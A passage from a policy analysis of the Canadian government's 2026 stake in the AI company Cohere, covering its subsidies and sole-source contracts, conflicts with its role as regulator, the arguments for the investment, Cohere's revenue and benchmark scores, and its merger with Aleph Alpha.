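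Some Canadian data centre operators objected that public money was helping CoreWeave, an American competitor. A senior official told The Logic that the choice of operator was up to Cohere, and that no other Canadian AI company was large enough on its own to justify a new facility. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process.

Conservative MP Michael Cooper later asked Solomon at the House of Commons ethics committee why the government had not required a Canadian company to build and run the data centre. He named eStruxture, which had operated 14 data centres. Solomon answered that the government had invested in a Canadian company and that "Government's not telling people how to do business" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*).

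The subsidy is a "partially conditionally repayable contribution" under an agreement that runs until April 2049, according to the federal record, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. Cohere may therefore have to repay some of it, though the record does not give the conditions, so Cooper went too far in saying it had "no strings attached". Cooper's point about the operator was better supported. Solomon's answer also raises doubts about the 2026 commitments, since enforcing them would mean telling Cohere how to do some of its business.

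The subsidy also creates a small conflict. As a possible creditor, Ottawa should want Cohere to repay as much as the agreement requires, but as a shareholder it gains a little from being lenient, because money that Cohere keeps supports the value of Ottawa's shares.

#### The government as a customer

The August 2025 memorandum between Ottawa and Cohere did not commit the government to buying anything, as BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported. Purchases followed within three months. The first public contract was a one-year, $339,000 licence to use a Cohere model in CanChat, the government's in-house AI assistant. That was tiny compared with the $2.17 billion that Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, planned to spend on IT operations that year (Hemmadi, 2026).

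Two larger contracts followed in March 2026, both for North, Cohere's system for creating and running AI agents that do office tasks. Shared Services Canada agreed to pay $1,356,000 and the innovation department $965,790 for up to 3,400 licences in total, or about $680 per licence for a year. Up to 1,400 of the innovation department's roughly 5,900 employees were to get access for work such as searching, summarising and drafting (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*).

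None of the three contracts went to open competition. Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* lists the CanChat licence as a sole-source purchase with one bid, and the department's record for its North contract shows the same. Both list "Exclusive Rights" as the reason, on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work. The notice *PR22111* on CanadaBuys, the federal procurement site, lists the same reason for the innovation department's purchase.

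A spokesperson for Shared Services Canada told Hemmadi that it chose North as "the only fully Canadian-developed agentic AI solution" that met Ottawa's requirements. If Ottawa requires a fully Canadian system and only one company makes one, no other company can compete. The requirement may be sensible for sensitive work, but Ottawa set it and had other options for at least some of these tasks. In 2025 the innovation department was testing a competing platform that its own staff had built.

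The known contracts total about $2.7 million, not counting the spy agency's contract, whose value is secret. That is about 2% of the US$100 million in yearly revenue that Cohere had reportedly reached by mid-2025, so the company has not depended on federal purchases. The conflict will matter more if Ottawa carries out its plan to become a major customer of its chosen champions.

If Ottawa cares only about profits, owning 4.5% of Cohere gives it little reason to overpay the company, because at most 4.5 cents of each extra dollar comes back through its share of earnings. The incentive to overpay is stronger if investors value Cohere at a multiple of its revenue. At 22 times revenue, a new $1 million yearly contract would add about $22 million to Cohere's value and about $1 million to the value of Ottawa's stake, enough to match the contract's first-year cost. Investors sometimes value fast-growing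 AI companies at higher multiples. The gain would exist only on paper, and it would vanish if investors decided that the government was buying from itself.

#### The government as regulator

Canada has no general AI law. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed to pass in the previous Parliament, and Solomon has said the government will write an updated framework rather than revive the whole bill. In a speech at the launch of the AI strategy in June 2026, Carney promised to protect Canadians' data, privacy and children (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*). The legislation was still taking shape that month, according to The Law Bytes Podcast.

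Cohere has an obvious interest in how these rules turn out. Its representatives communicated with federal officials 45 times in 2025 up to mid-September, and 14 of those contacts concerned procurement, according to *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (Hemmadi, 2025). They also lobbied the branch of the innovation department that drafts legislation. This is ordinary lobbying, but since October 2026 the government has also had a financial interest in how the rules turn out.

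A privacy law that limited the data companies may use for training could raise Cohere's costs. If such a law cut Cohere's value by 5%, a fully paid federal stake would lose about $80 million. A rule that required public bodies to use Canadian models would probably raise the stake's value. Changes to copyright law could also affect Cohere. A group of publishers that includes the *Toronto Star* sued it for infringement in 2025, and a change in Canadian law on AI training could affect similar claims brought in Canada. The sums are small for a federal government, but the political pressure may be greater, since ministers who have called Cohere a national champion would be embarrassed if their own rules held it back.

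The conflicts centre on the innovation department. It awarded the $240 million, it uses North, and its officials draft AI legislation. Solomon speaks for the government on AI law and also promotes the investment.

#### The government's reply and the usual safeguards

The government presents much of this overlap as deliberate. Solomon told Hemmadi in June 2025 that Ottawa "should be unapologetic about championing our champions" and wanted to use its buying power to help Canadian companies grow and sell abroad. On this view, a subsidy, a contract and a stake all serve the same aim, and a government that invested in Cohere but bought its own AI from Microsoft would look foolish. The argument is reasonable for subsidies and purchases, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about regulation, because the government also has to protect people whom Cohere's products may harm.

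On ownership, the government can point out that the investment is "commercial" and that CDEV negotiated it. The OECD recommends that governments separate the people who manage state shareholdings from those who regulate the market. Having CDEV hold the shares would fit that advice if ministers let it decide how to vote them and the officials who write AI rules have no part in managing the stake. Carney announced the investment himself, with Gomez and Solomon beside him, which did little to suggest that ministers were keeping their distance.

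Audits can reveal problems later. Federal law requires a special examination of most Crown corporations at least once every ten years, to check that they protect their assets and manage their resources properly. CDEV publishes the results, but an examination could easily come after Cohere's 2030 deadlines. A yearly audit of the five commitments, with published results, would be more useful.

Open tenders are the simplest safeguard for purchases, and Ottawa will soon have chances to use them. The CanChat licence ran until 5 November 2026, a week after Carney's announcement, and both North contracts expire in March 2027. If departments still want the software, they could invite bids from other suppliers, then publish how North compares on price and performance. Another sole-source award would be harder to defend than in 2025, because Ottawa is also becoming a shareholder in Cohere.

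## The reasons given for the investment and the objections to them

Ottawa had already subsidised Cohere's computing and bought its software before the October deal, so it has to explain why it should also own shares. Carney and his ministers have given five reasons: Cohere needs a lot of capital, Canada needs AI that it controls, promising companies keep leaving, the public should share in the profits, and other governments do the same. Some of these are better reasons for supporting AI in Canada than for buying part of one company.

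### Scale and the test of additionality

The argument from scale is that only very large companies can compete in advanced AI, and Canadian investors do not supply enough capital to build one, so the state has to put in some of the money. This follows only if foreign investors are unwilling to fill the gap, or would ask for something Canada does not want to give, such as moving the company to California.

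Few people dispute the first premise. The government's June strategy calls AI "a game of scale that is dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers", according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used against Canadians* (2026). Hyperscalers are companies like Amazon and Microsoft that run enormous data centres. Adam Chambers, the Conservative MP who was withholding judgment on the deal, disputes the second premise. He told McIntyre that Canada has very large pension plans and plenty of investors interested in technology, and asked "what's the gap the government was trying to fill". If the terms were good, he said, they should have attracted enough private money.

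Economists call this a question of additionality, meaning the difference between what happened with public money and what would have happened without it. For a financing round:

additional capital = total raised with Ottawa − total raised without Ottawa

Suppose Cohere raises the full $7 billion, including $5.4 billion from other investors. If those investors would have put in the same amount without Ottawa, the federal money adds $1.6 billion. If they would also have bought Ottawa's shares, the federal money adds nothing because it has crowded out private money. If they invested $1 billion of their total only because Ottawa took part, the federal money adds $2.6 billion because it has crowded in private money.

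No one can know how the round would have gone without Ottawa, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In August 2025, investors wanted more Cohere shares than the company was selling, which suggests that it had enough backers. But that round was only a tenth of the size of the Series E. The target for the Series E grew by at least US$2 billion between September and late October 2026. Ottawa's US$1.14 billion is too small to account for the whole increase, and the government was already part of the September talks. Perhaps its commitment drew in other investors, or perhaps demand was strong enough without it. It would help to know whether Cohere turned away any private investors in October.

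Chambers is right that the money exists in Canada. The country's eight largest public pension managers look after more than $2 trillion, and $1.6 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of that. But their job is to earn returns for pensioners, and they can invest anywhere in the world. If several of them looked at the Series E and declined, that would support the claim that there is a gap, but it would also raise doubts about whether the shares were worth the price.

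Carney calls the investment commercial, but the better the terms are for an ordinary investor, the less Cohere needs the state's money. The government can reply that Canada benefits in ways that Cohere's shareholders do not, for example when engineers trained at Cohere start other companies. That is a legitimate reason for public investment, but it justifies accepting a lower return than a private investor would, and the government has not said that it is doing so.

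A better reply is that private funding can become scarce. McIntyre (2026), in *Huang's Nvidia exit puts financing of Canada's AI boom under scrutiny*, reports that Nvidia plans to be more selective in its investments after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, which could make it harder for companies expanding in Canada to raise money. Nvidia had already joined Cohere's funding round by then, but Cohere will probably need another. A public investor would add most when private investors are reluctant to invest, but Ottawa invested in a year when they were willing to pay far more for Cohere than in 2025.

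The question of additionality also applies to what Cohere does with the money. When Ottawa granted the company $240 million in 2024, it said the money would "enable Cohere to secure enough private capital" for its partners to build a data centre. The subsidy was to cover about a third of the project, but that share does not show that the rest of the funding depended on it. Cohere has now promised to commit $1.7 billion to computing in Canada, but a company with a $4 billion plan for research and infrastructure might have spent much of that $1.7 billion anyway.

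### Which layer of AI the stake makes sovereign

Carney made the sovereignty argument when he launched the strategy. Canadians will rely on AI for business and public services, and whoever controls it can see their data and set the terms of use. A few foreign companies control it now, and Canada, he said, "lacks the leverage to push back", so it needs its own suppliers.

The strategy is to build "key sovereign capabilities" at home where possible, but also to work with trusted allies or buy existing products where appropriate. To justify investing in Cohere, the government therefore has to show that Canada should build up its own developer of language models rather than buy existing products, and that owning shares gives Canada control it would otherwise lack. Whether these claims hold depends on the layer of the technology.

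| Layer | Who controls it | What the federal stake adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The customer, if it runs Cohere's model on its own machines | Nothing directly |
| Computers | Mostly foreign suppliers: Nvidia makes chips, and CoreWeave runs the subsidised data centre in Ontario | A promise of more computing in Canada |
| Model | Cohere, which develops and updates it | Money for further development |
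| Ownership | More than 60 investors, Canadian and foreign | About 4.5% of the shares, plus any rights in the secret contract |

When a customer uses a hosted service instead of its own machines, the host's nationality matters because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, raised concerns about data sovereignty because CoreWeave is based in New Jersey. Encryption can reduce the risk of US authorities gaining access to the data, but a federal stake in Cohere does not affect it.

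A year before the deal, Julie Sobowale made a related objection in The Walrus' *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025). Canada still had no national AI rules, she wrote, and the government could be risking the data sovereignty it wanted to defend by pressing ahead with Cohere to speed up adoption. She suggested following the European Union's AI Act instead. Such a law would protect Canadians whichever company's model they used, but it would not give them a Canadian model to choose.

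The stake does least to secure the computers Cohere needs. Nvidia has about 90% of the chip market, according to *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* (McIntyre, 2026). The American government decides which countries may buy Nvidia's most advanced products. If Washington restricted sales to Canada, chips already installed in Ontario would keep working, but Cohere could not easily expand.

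Sovereignty is a better reason for investing in model development. A ministry with its own copy of a Cohere model could keep using it if the company failed or an American rival bought it. But the ministry would stop getting updates, and language models go out of date quickly. Public money helps keep the developer in business so that updates continue. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would give the ministry the same control over its data at little cost, but the ministry would have no developer under Canadian law to ask for changes.

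Trinh cites the research firm CB Insights, which counts more than 60 investors in Cohere. The largest include foreign companies, and the government does not seem to mind. When Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha in April, Solomon said "It fits our sovereignty" (The Wire Report, *‘It fits our sovereignty’*, 2026). Carney announced the federal investment at a Canada–EU summit, and the strategy calls for "a coalition of aligned democracies" that pool their computing and research. The government seems to want Canada and its allies to be independent of the American and Chinese giants, which is more achievable than an all-Canadian AI industry.

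The Canadian and German governments are now both counting on Cohere. Before the merger, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told The Logic that AI touches on sovereignty for his country and for Europe, and that "we need strong players". The two governments' interests will mostly coincide, but if chips ran short and Cohere had to choose between a German and a Canadian ministry, Canada's 4.5% stake would not be enough to determine the choice.

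### Whether shares would have kept Taalas and Tenstorrent

Solomon argues that founders have less reason to leave Canada if they can get capital at home. In his podcast interview with Soltys, he said that Canada pays to educate researchers and start companies, and then "someone else harvests it" and the country loses the intellectual property and the headquarters (Riehl, 2026, *Q&A*). In the official announcement, he said that nobody should have to leave Canada to build a company that succeeds around the world.

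Soltys had asked him about two chip companies. One of them, Tenstorrent, was founded in Toronto in 2016 and moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023. According to *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?* (Soltys, 2026), the move was meant to help the company raise money and eventually list on a stock exchange. Tenstorrent has since announced more than US$2 billion in funding, including US$1.5 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of US$6.2 billion. It still has about 200 employees in Toronto.

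Three people who had worked at both AMD and Tenstorrent founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. The company builds an AI model directly into the circuits of a chip, which makes the chip faster and cheaper to run but ties it to that model. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy the company for an undisclosed price. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said AMD would provide "scale, engineering resources and global reach" (Scott, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*).

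Federal equity might have kept Tenstorrent in Canada, because money was one of its reasons for leaving. Ottawa would not have had to supply all US$2 billion, since foreign investors buy shares in companies based in Canada, as Cohere's rounds show. But it would have had to invest before 2023 and make keeping the headquarters in Canada a condition. Tenstorrent listed Export Development Canada, a federal body, and an Ontario hospital workers' pension plan among the investors in its December 2024 round, but the company was already American by then and has remained so. Its valuation has risen from US$2.6 billion to US$6.2 billion since that round, so the Canadian investors have probably made money.

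The Taalas sale would have been harder to prevent. More capital could have let the founders stay independent for longer, but it could not have given them AMD's engineers and customers. A small federal stake would have stopped the sale only if it came with a veto. A veto would make founders who hope to sell to an American company reluctant to take federal money, and the companies most willing to accept it might be the ones nobody was trying to buy.

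People in the chip industry ask for more than investment. In *America loves Canadian chips* (Scott, 2026), Paul Slaby, who runs Canada's Semiconductor Council, and Niraj Mathur, head of the chip company Blumind, say that a company like Taalas also needs major customers and tax incentives. Hamid Arabzadeh, chief executive of Ranovus, asked for "affirmative action" for growing Canadian chip companies, "like China did to create Huawei". The need for customers is plausible, since Carney says that only 12% of Canadian businesses use AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also blamed slow adoption for driving startups abroad. Solomon accepts much of this and lists computing and customers alongside capital as ways to keep companies in Canada. He also points to the productivity mega-deduction, which lowers the cost of staying for every company and, he says, brings the effective tax rate on new business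 investment down to 6.4%.

Solomon is also not entirely consistent about what counts as a loss. When Soltys brought up Tenstorrent, the minister seemed content for companies that are now foreign to keep hiring in Canada, saying "We want that". If 200 jobs in Toronto are good enough, Canada loses less when a headquarters moves and has less reason to spend large sums to prevent it. Tenstorrent is a poor candidate for federal help if headquarters and patents are what matter, yet it has met federal officials five times in six months to seek government contracts and funding for computing. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, warns that economic development policy will become "meaningless" if any company with some historic link to Canada can qualify.

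The argument that investment keeps a company in the country is weaker for Cohere than the chip cases suggest. Gomez said in 2025 that the company was not for sale, and it kept its Canadian headquarters when it merged with Aleph Alpha. The stake may be a sensible precaution in case Cohere changes its mind, but there is no public evidence that it was about to leave.

### A public share in the gains, and in the losses

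Carney also argued that if public money helps make a company valuable, in AI or any other industry, the public should get some of that value. A grant returns none of it, so by this reasoning Ottawa should take shares.

The chance of a gain is a good reason for a government to buy shares rather than give a grant once it has decided to support a company, but it does not show that the government should spend the money in the first place. At a fair market price, that chance only compensates for the chance of a loss. The $1.6 billion is roughly $39 for each of Canada's approximately 41.5 million people. They would lose that if Cohere failed and gain about $77 each if the shares tripled. Either amount would reach them through the federal budget, so hardly anyone would notice it.

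Ottawa would also share in Cohere's success through corporate tax, even if it owned no shares. The general federal rate is 15%, so the government would collect about 15 cents of each dollar of taxable profit that Cohere earns in Canada. A 4.5% owner's share of that dollar, after federal and Ontario tax, is about 3 cents. However, Cohere can use past losses to reduce its tax bill, and it may earn much of its profit abroad. Shares would cover those foreign profits, and could pay off years before Cohere makes any profit. The stake therefore adds to the public benefit, but accounts for a smaller part of it than the phrase "a share in that success" suggests.

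Critics on the left doubt that the benefits will reach most people. In *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (Perspectives Journal, 2026), written before the deal, Madison Lee calls the government's AI policy trickle-down economics. She argues that it favours large corporations while the government cuts public spending, and that it relies on American technology giants despite the talk of sovereignty. A stake partly addresses her objection because it gives the public a direct return. But someone who loses a job to software like Cohere's benefits from that return only if the government spends it on retraining or income support.

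### What the example of other countries proves

Champagne supported the deal by noting that other countries have their own AI champions. This is weak evidence that the policy works, because it shows only what governments have chosen to do, and governments copy one another. Most of their investments in AI companies are also too recent to have succeeded or failed. Arabzadeh's example of Huawei is also weak evidence, because people remember Huawei's growth and forget the champions that did not grow.

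One argument for the investment is that if foreign governments give Cohere's rivals cheap capital, Cohere could lose to companies that are no better than it is. Canada would then have to match the support or let Cohere lose. If Cohere lost, though, Canadian customers would get AI that foreign taxpayers had helped pay for. Matching the support is therefore worth the cost only if depending on foreign suppliers is harmful, which is the sovereignty argument. And if the advantages of scale leave room for only a few successful companies, each additional country that backs a champion lowers the chances of all the others.

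Foreign governments also buy stakes in Canadian companies. The Tyee's *Say Hi Tech Bro Carney* (2025) criticised Ottawa for responding calmly when the Trump administration bought stakes in two Canadian critical-minerals companies. If such purchases are a threat, Ottawa can respond by reviewing foreign investments, without buying stakes itself.

### Picking winners, and Balsillie's objection

Technology leaders and nationalists celebrated the Cohere deal, Scott reports, while policy specialists questioned the size of the investment and whether government should be "picking winners" at all. The long-standing objection to picking winners is that officials usually know less than investors about which company will succeed, and lose none of their own money if they are wrong. Ministers also find it hard to stop supporting a company once they have praised it in public.

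The government can answer the first objection, because private investors had picked Cohere years earlier. That does not answer the other objections or settle how much the government should invest. Private funds limit their losses by investing in many companies, but Ottawa has committed nearly as much to Cohere alone as it recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital.

National champions also tend to have ties to government. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, sat on the AI strategy task force, which critics called too industry-heavy, according to The Tyee. Patrick Pichette, who once urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion, left its board to become the government's head of digital transformation. In November he told MPs that he had not been in contact with the company since leaving and would stay out of government business involving it (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick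 Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). Neither case shows that anyone acted improperly, but a recommendation from someone with ties to a company is weak evidence that it deserves public money.

The technology sector is also divided. Jim Balsillie, who helped build BlackBerry and chairs the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, argues that the deal undermines the case for strategic investment, according to a National Post column by John Ivison in early November 2026. His objection is unusual because he wants the state to do more for Canadian companies. He has urged Ottawa to treat data as a strategic national asset and put domestic firms ahead of foreign investment (Dobby, 2025, *Ex-BlackBerry CEO Urges Canada to Shield Itself From 'Trump Doctrine'*), and he told BetaKit that federal support for intellectual property was "small and token at best". He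 has also criticized large federal investments before, calling the subsidies for electric-vehicle battery plants "disastrous" (Ivison, 2025, *Canada’s multi-billion dollar bet on EV battery plants is 'disastrous' policy*).

A deal like this could hurt the cause Balsillie supports. Strategic investment makes sense when the public gets something that an ordinary shareholder would not, such as control over patents or a say in where the work happens. Ottawa may have obtained such rights from Cohere, but it has not shown that it did. If the company does badly, voters will remember a $1.6 billion loss that brought the public no benefit, and a later government will find it harder to defend a better-designed investment. Ottawa could weaken the objection by publishing whatever rights it has. If it has none, Balsillie's worry is well founded even if the shares do well, since a profit alone would not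 show that the investment was strategic.

Public opinion on the investment is less clear. In August 2025 the polling firm Leger found that 85% of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI, and that Canadians were about evenly split on whether it was good or harmful for society. In a KPMG survey of public servants that Policy Options cites, 94% said that Canadian data used in large language models must be stored in the country. These results suggest support for regulation and local data storage, but neither survey included a question about whether the government should own part of an AI company.

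## Whether Cohere is strong enough to be a champion

Champagne believes Cohere can be a "global" champion. The company sells to customers who want AI on their own systems, and its sales are growing quickly. But its models score far below those of its main rivals on independent tests, and it has much less money to spend on catching up.

### What Cohere's customers pay for

Cohere's main language models are called Command. Two workplace products run on its models: North, the agent system that federal departments license, and Compass, which searches a company's internal records, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private installations, either on customers' own servers or in a part of a cloud closed to other users.

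Suppose a bank employee asks North which loan agreements contain a certain clause. One model finds documents whose meaning is close to the question, another ranks them, and Command writes an answer from the best matches. All this can run in the bank's own data centre, and banks pay for that because they owe their clients confidentiality. The German submarine builder TKMS, another customer, has even stronger reasons to keep its files off other companies' servers.

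Large customers also pay Cohere to adapt its software. By August 2025 it had built customised versions of North for RBC, Bell and the Saudi telecom company STC, The Logic reported. This work matters commercially because Cohere's licence lets anyone download its best general model, Command A+, and use it in a business for free. A customer with good engineers could install the model without paying Cohere, so the company has to earn its money from North, installation and support.

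### Revenue, customers and the missing losses

Nearly all the publicly available figures about Cohere come from the company itself. It told investors in a February 2026 memo that it had ended 2025 with US$240 million in annual recurring revenue, above its target of US$200 million. CNBC obtained the memo and Cohere declined to comment on it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. Sacra puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue a year earlier at US$62 million.

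Cohere did not give an amount when it reported growth of more than 165% in the year to September 2026, but earlier figures allow an estimate. According to the memo, growth was more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025, but the rise from US$62 million to US$240 million implies about 40%. Counting back one quarter from US$240 million at those rates gives US$160 million to US$171 million at the end of September 2025. Growth of 165% from there gives roughly US$425 million to US$455 million a year later.

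If that is right, growth has slowed to 21% to 24% a quarter in 2026, about half the 2025 rate. That would still be fast for a company of this size. But Series E investors valued Cohere at about 47 times its recurring revenue, a price that makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly for years.

The customer count is harder to interpret. Cohere reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, so it had only about 15 in autumn 2025. Revenue grew much less, so average revenue per customer must have fallen by almost 90%, from around US$11 million to US$1.5 million. Fifteen also seems low for a company that had been selling models for years. Cohere may be counting only certain customers, such as those using North, which became widely available in August 2025. In that case, the twentyfold rise mostly reflects a new product's first year of growth.

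The named customers are more persuasive evidence than the total. Dina lists Bell, Fujitsu, RBC, TD Bank and PwC, and Trinh adds the Aston Martin Aramco racing team. These large organisations could afford any supplier, though Bell is also an investor.

Cohere does not appear to have published a profit or loss. The memo reported a gross margin of about 70%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. On US$440 million of revenue, that would leave about US$310 million a year for research, training new models, sales staff and everything else. Cohere is trying to raise up to US$5 billion, about 16 times as much, so it presumably expects to spend far more than it earns.

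A stock market listing would settle whether Cohere is strong enough, because the company would first have to publish audited accounts. According to BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026), Gomez said in 2025 that a listing could come "soon", but told the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2026 that the timing was uncertain.

### How the models score

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. In the version released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 60% of the index is based on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests.

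Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* gives Cohere's model a score of 6, compared with a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. The table compares Cohere's two highest-scoring models with leading closed models and strong open-weight ones, using scores from October and November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Can customers download it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
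| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Promised for November 2026 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Yes | 32 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | Yes | 6 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | Yes | 3 |

The top of the table went out of date within a day, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. The scores for DeepSeek, GLM and Claude Haiku come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), and the score for North Mini Code comes from Artificial Analysis.

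Command A+ looked better when it came out in May. It scored 37 on an earlier version of the index, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). It looks weaker now because Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder and given more weight to long practical tasks, which spread the models further apart.

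Cohere's models are improving too. Its own charts, which VentureBeat reproduced, show Command A+ scoring 25% on a hard test of coding in a computer terminal, up from 3% for the previous generation, and 85% on a simulated telecom support test, up from 37%. But VentureBeat found that Command A+ trailed the latest Chinese open models in coding and general ability.

### Whether customers need the strongest model

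Many customers probably do not need the most capable model. A model that summarises a contract correctly is good enough for that job, even if another model can also solve research problems in physics. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Cohere’s Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO*, sees Cohere's growth as part of a shift from sheer scale to specialised, cheaper models.

Command A+ also ranked first in May on a measure of how seldom a model makes up an answer when it does not know the right one, a strength that a bank might value more than brilliance. It answered 9% of the test's factual questions correctly. On the rest, it declined to answer 86% of the time and gave a wrong answer 14% of the time. It would be a poor source of general knowledge, but inside a bank it mostly works from the bank's own documents, so the facts it learned in training matter less.

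The index gives only 5% of its weight to avoiding made-up answers, so it may understate what Cohere's customers get. But a rough calculation suggests a more serious weakness, which is that Command A+ earns almost no points for coding, science or office work. If it did as well on the current tests as on the May versions, its 86% for avoiding made-up answers would contribute about 4.3 points to the index, its 9% accuracy another 0.9, and its 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, another 1.1. These add up to 6.3 points, slightly more than its whole score. The sum is not exact, because Artificial Analysis has changed these tests since May.

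The office work result matters most because North is designed for office work. An agent that files an expense claim or checks a supplier may need 20 steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 correctly about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% a step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Small differences between models can therefore decide whether an agent is useful, and customers who were happy with a weaker model for summaries may want a stronger one for agents. Cohere can narrow the gap by tuning its models to a customer's tasks, which a general index does not measure.

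Offering private deployment does not fully protect Cohere from competition, since a bank could run GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's model on the same servers. Some customers will refuse Chinese models on security grounds, and for them Cohere's Canadian nationality is a selling point. Ottawa restricted the DeepSeek chatbot on government devices in 2025. Other customers will compare price and quality, where Cohere is weaker.

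### Money and computing compared with rival labs

Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion before the Series E, according to SiliconANGLE. A full round would bring in about three times that amount, but the round would still be small by the standards of the leading American labs. OpenAI raised more than US$110 billion in early 2026, and Anthropic raised US$30 billion in February. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq in November and ended its first day worth nearly US$1.3 trillion, about 50 times Cohere's value with all the new money included.

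The gap in computing is just as wide. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about US$600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is US$120 billion a year:

Cohere's full round / OpenAI's average yearly computing spend = 5 / 120 ≈ 4%

Cohere's whole funding round would pay for about 15 days of OpenAI's planned computing at its average rate of spending. It would cover more days in the early years, because OpenAI's spending will probably rise, but Cohere also has to pay for staff and acquisitions out of the same money.

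Cohere's business differs from OpenAI's, so the comparison does not rule it out as a champion. OpenAI runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people and pays for the computers that answer them, whereas many of Cohere's customers supply their own. Cohere's models are also relatively small. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 25 billion of them at a time, which keeps running costs down. Cohere also avoids the large expense of designing chips, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all doing, according to *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (Nichols, 2026). However, this leaves Cohere dependent on Nvidia.

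Mistral, a Paris company with French state backing, is a fairer comparison. Like Cohere, it sells models that customers can run themselves. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and borrowed US$830 million in March 2026 for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. If Cohere's round fills, it would be about two and a half times the size of Mistral's 2025 round.

Cohere and Mistral have also made models of similar quality. North Mini Code, Cohere's small coding model, scored 27.6 in June on the older index and Mistral Small 4 scored 27.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026). Cohere's model has about a quarter as many parameters, so its design is cheaper. Cohere can afford to compete with Mistral, but not with OpenAI on scale. A Canadian government that wants a model at the frontier would need far more than $1.6 billion.

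### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere has tried to grow by combining with Aleph Alpha, a German company in the same position. Aleph Alpha, also founded in 2019, had moved from building broad language models to specialised ones for regulated organisations. Many of its customers are public bodies in the European Union. On 24 April 2026, the two companies announced a plan to "join forces", subject to approval by their shareholders and the authorities.

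Schwarz, the owner of the Lidl supermarkets, pledged €500 million to the Series E the same day. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement from its technology arm, Schwarz Digits, describes the money as "structured financing". That term can cover loans and convertible debt as well as shares, so the amount alone does not show how large a stake Schwarz will have in Cohere.

Schwarz also gains business for its cloud service, STACKIT, which will be the "technical backbone" of the alliance and will host the combined company's software for customers who do not want to run their own machines. This gives a German ministry a supplier outside American control. Some of Schwarz's investment could also return to it as hosting fees.

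The merger was not complete when Ottawa announced its own investment. McLauchlan reported on 29 October that Cohere was "in the final steps" of acquiring Aleph Alpha, and neither company appears to have announced completion by early December. The word "acquiring" suggests that Cohere is the dominant partner, which was not clear from the April announcement. That announcement also omitted how the two sets of owners would divide the combined company and where its German headquarters would be.

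The split could make Schwarz, a German retailer, a larger shareholder in Cohere than the Canadian government. Suppose, for illustration, that Aleph Alpha's owners receive 10% of Cohere before the Series E and that Schwarz owns half of Aleph Alpha. After dilution by a full round, Schwarz would hold about 4% from the merger. If its €500 million all went into shares at the Series E price, it would get about another 2.4%. Its total would be about 6.4%, compared with Ottawa's estimated 4.5%.

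Cohere can still reasonably call itself Canadian if it keeps its headquarters in Canada, as promised, since a company that sells worldwide will always have foreign customers and owners. But the merger lets the German government claim Cohere as its champion too, and each country will want research jobs and attention to its own needs.

Cohere's products already reflect its European ambitions. Cohere says Command A+ covers 48 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. It covers none of Canada's Indigenous languages. That choice is sensible for a company with most of its market abroad, but Ottawa might have chosen differently.

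### Gomez's claim about size

Trinh reports that when Carney announced the investment, Gomez said, "We now have the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as an AI company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is worth more than US$1 trillion. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing for AI, had a market value of more than US$20 billion in late 2025.

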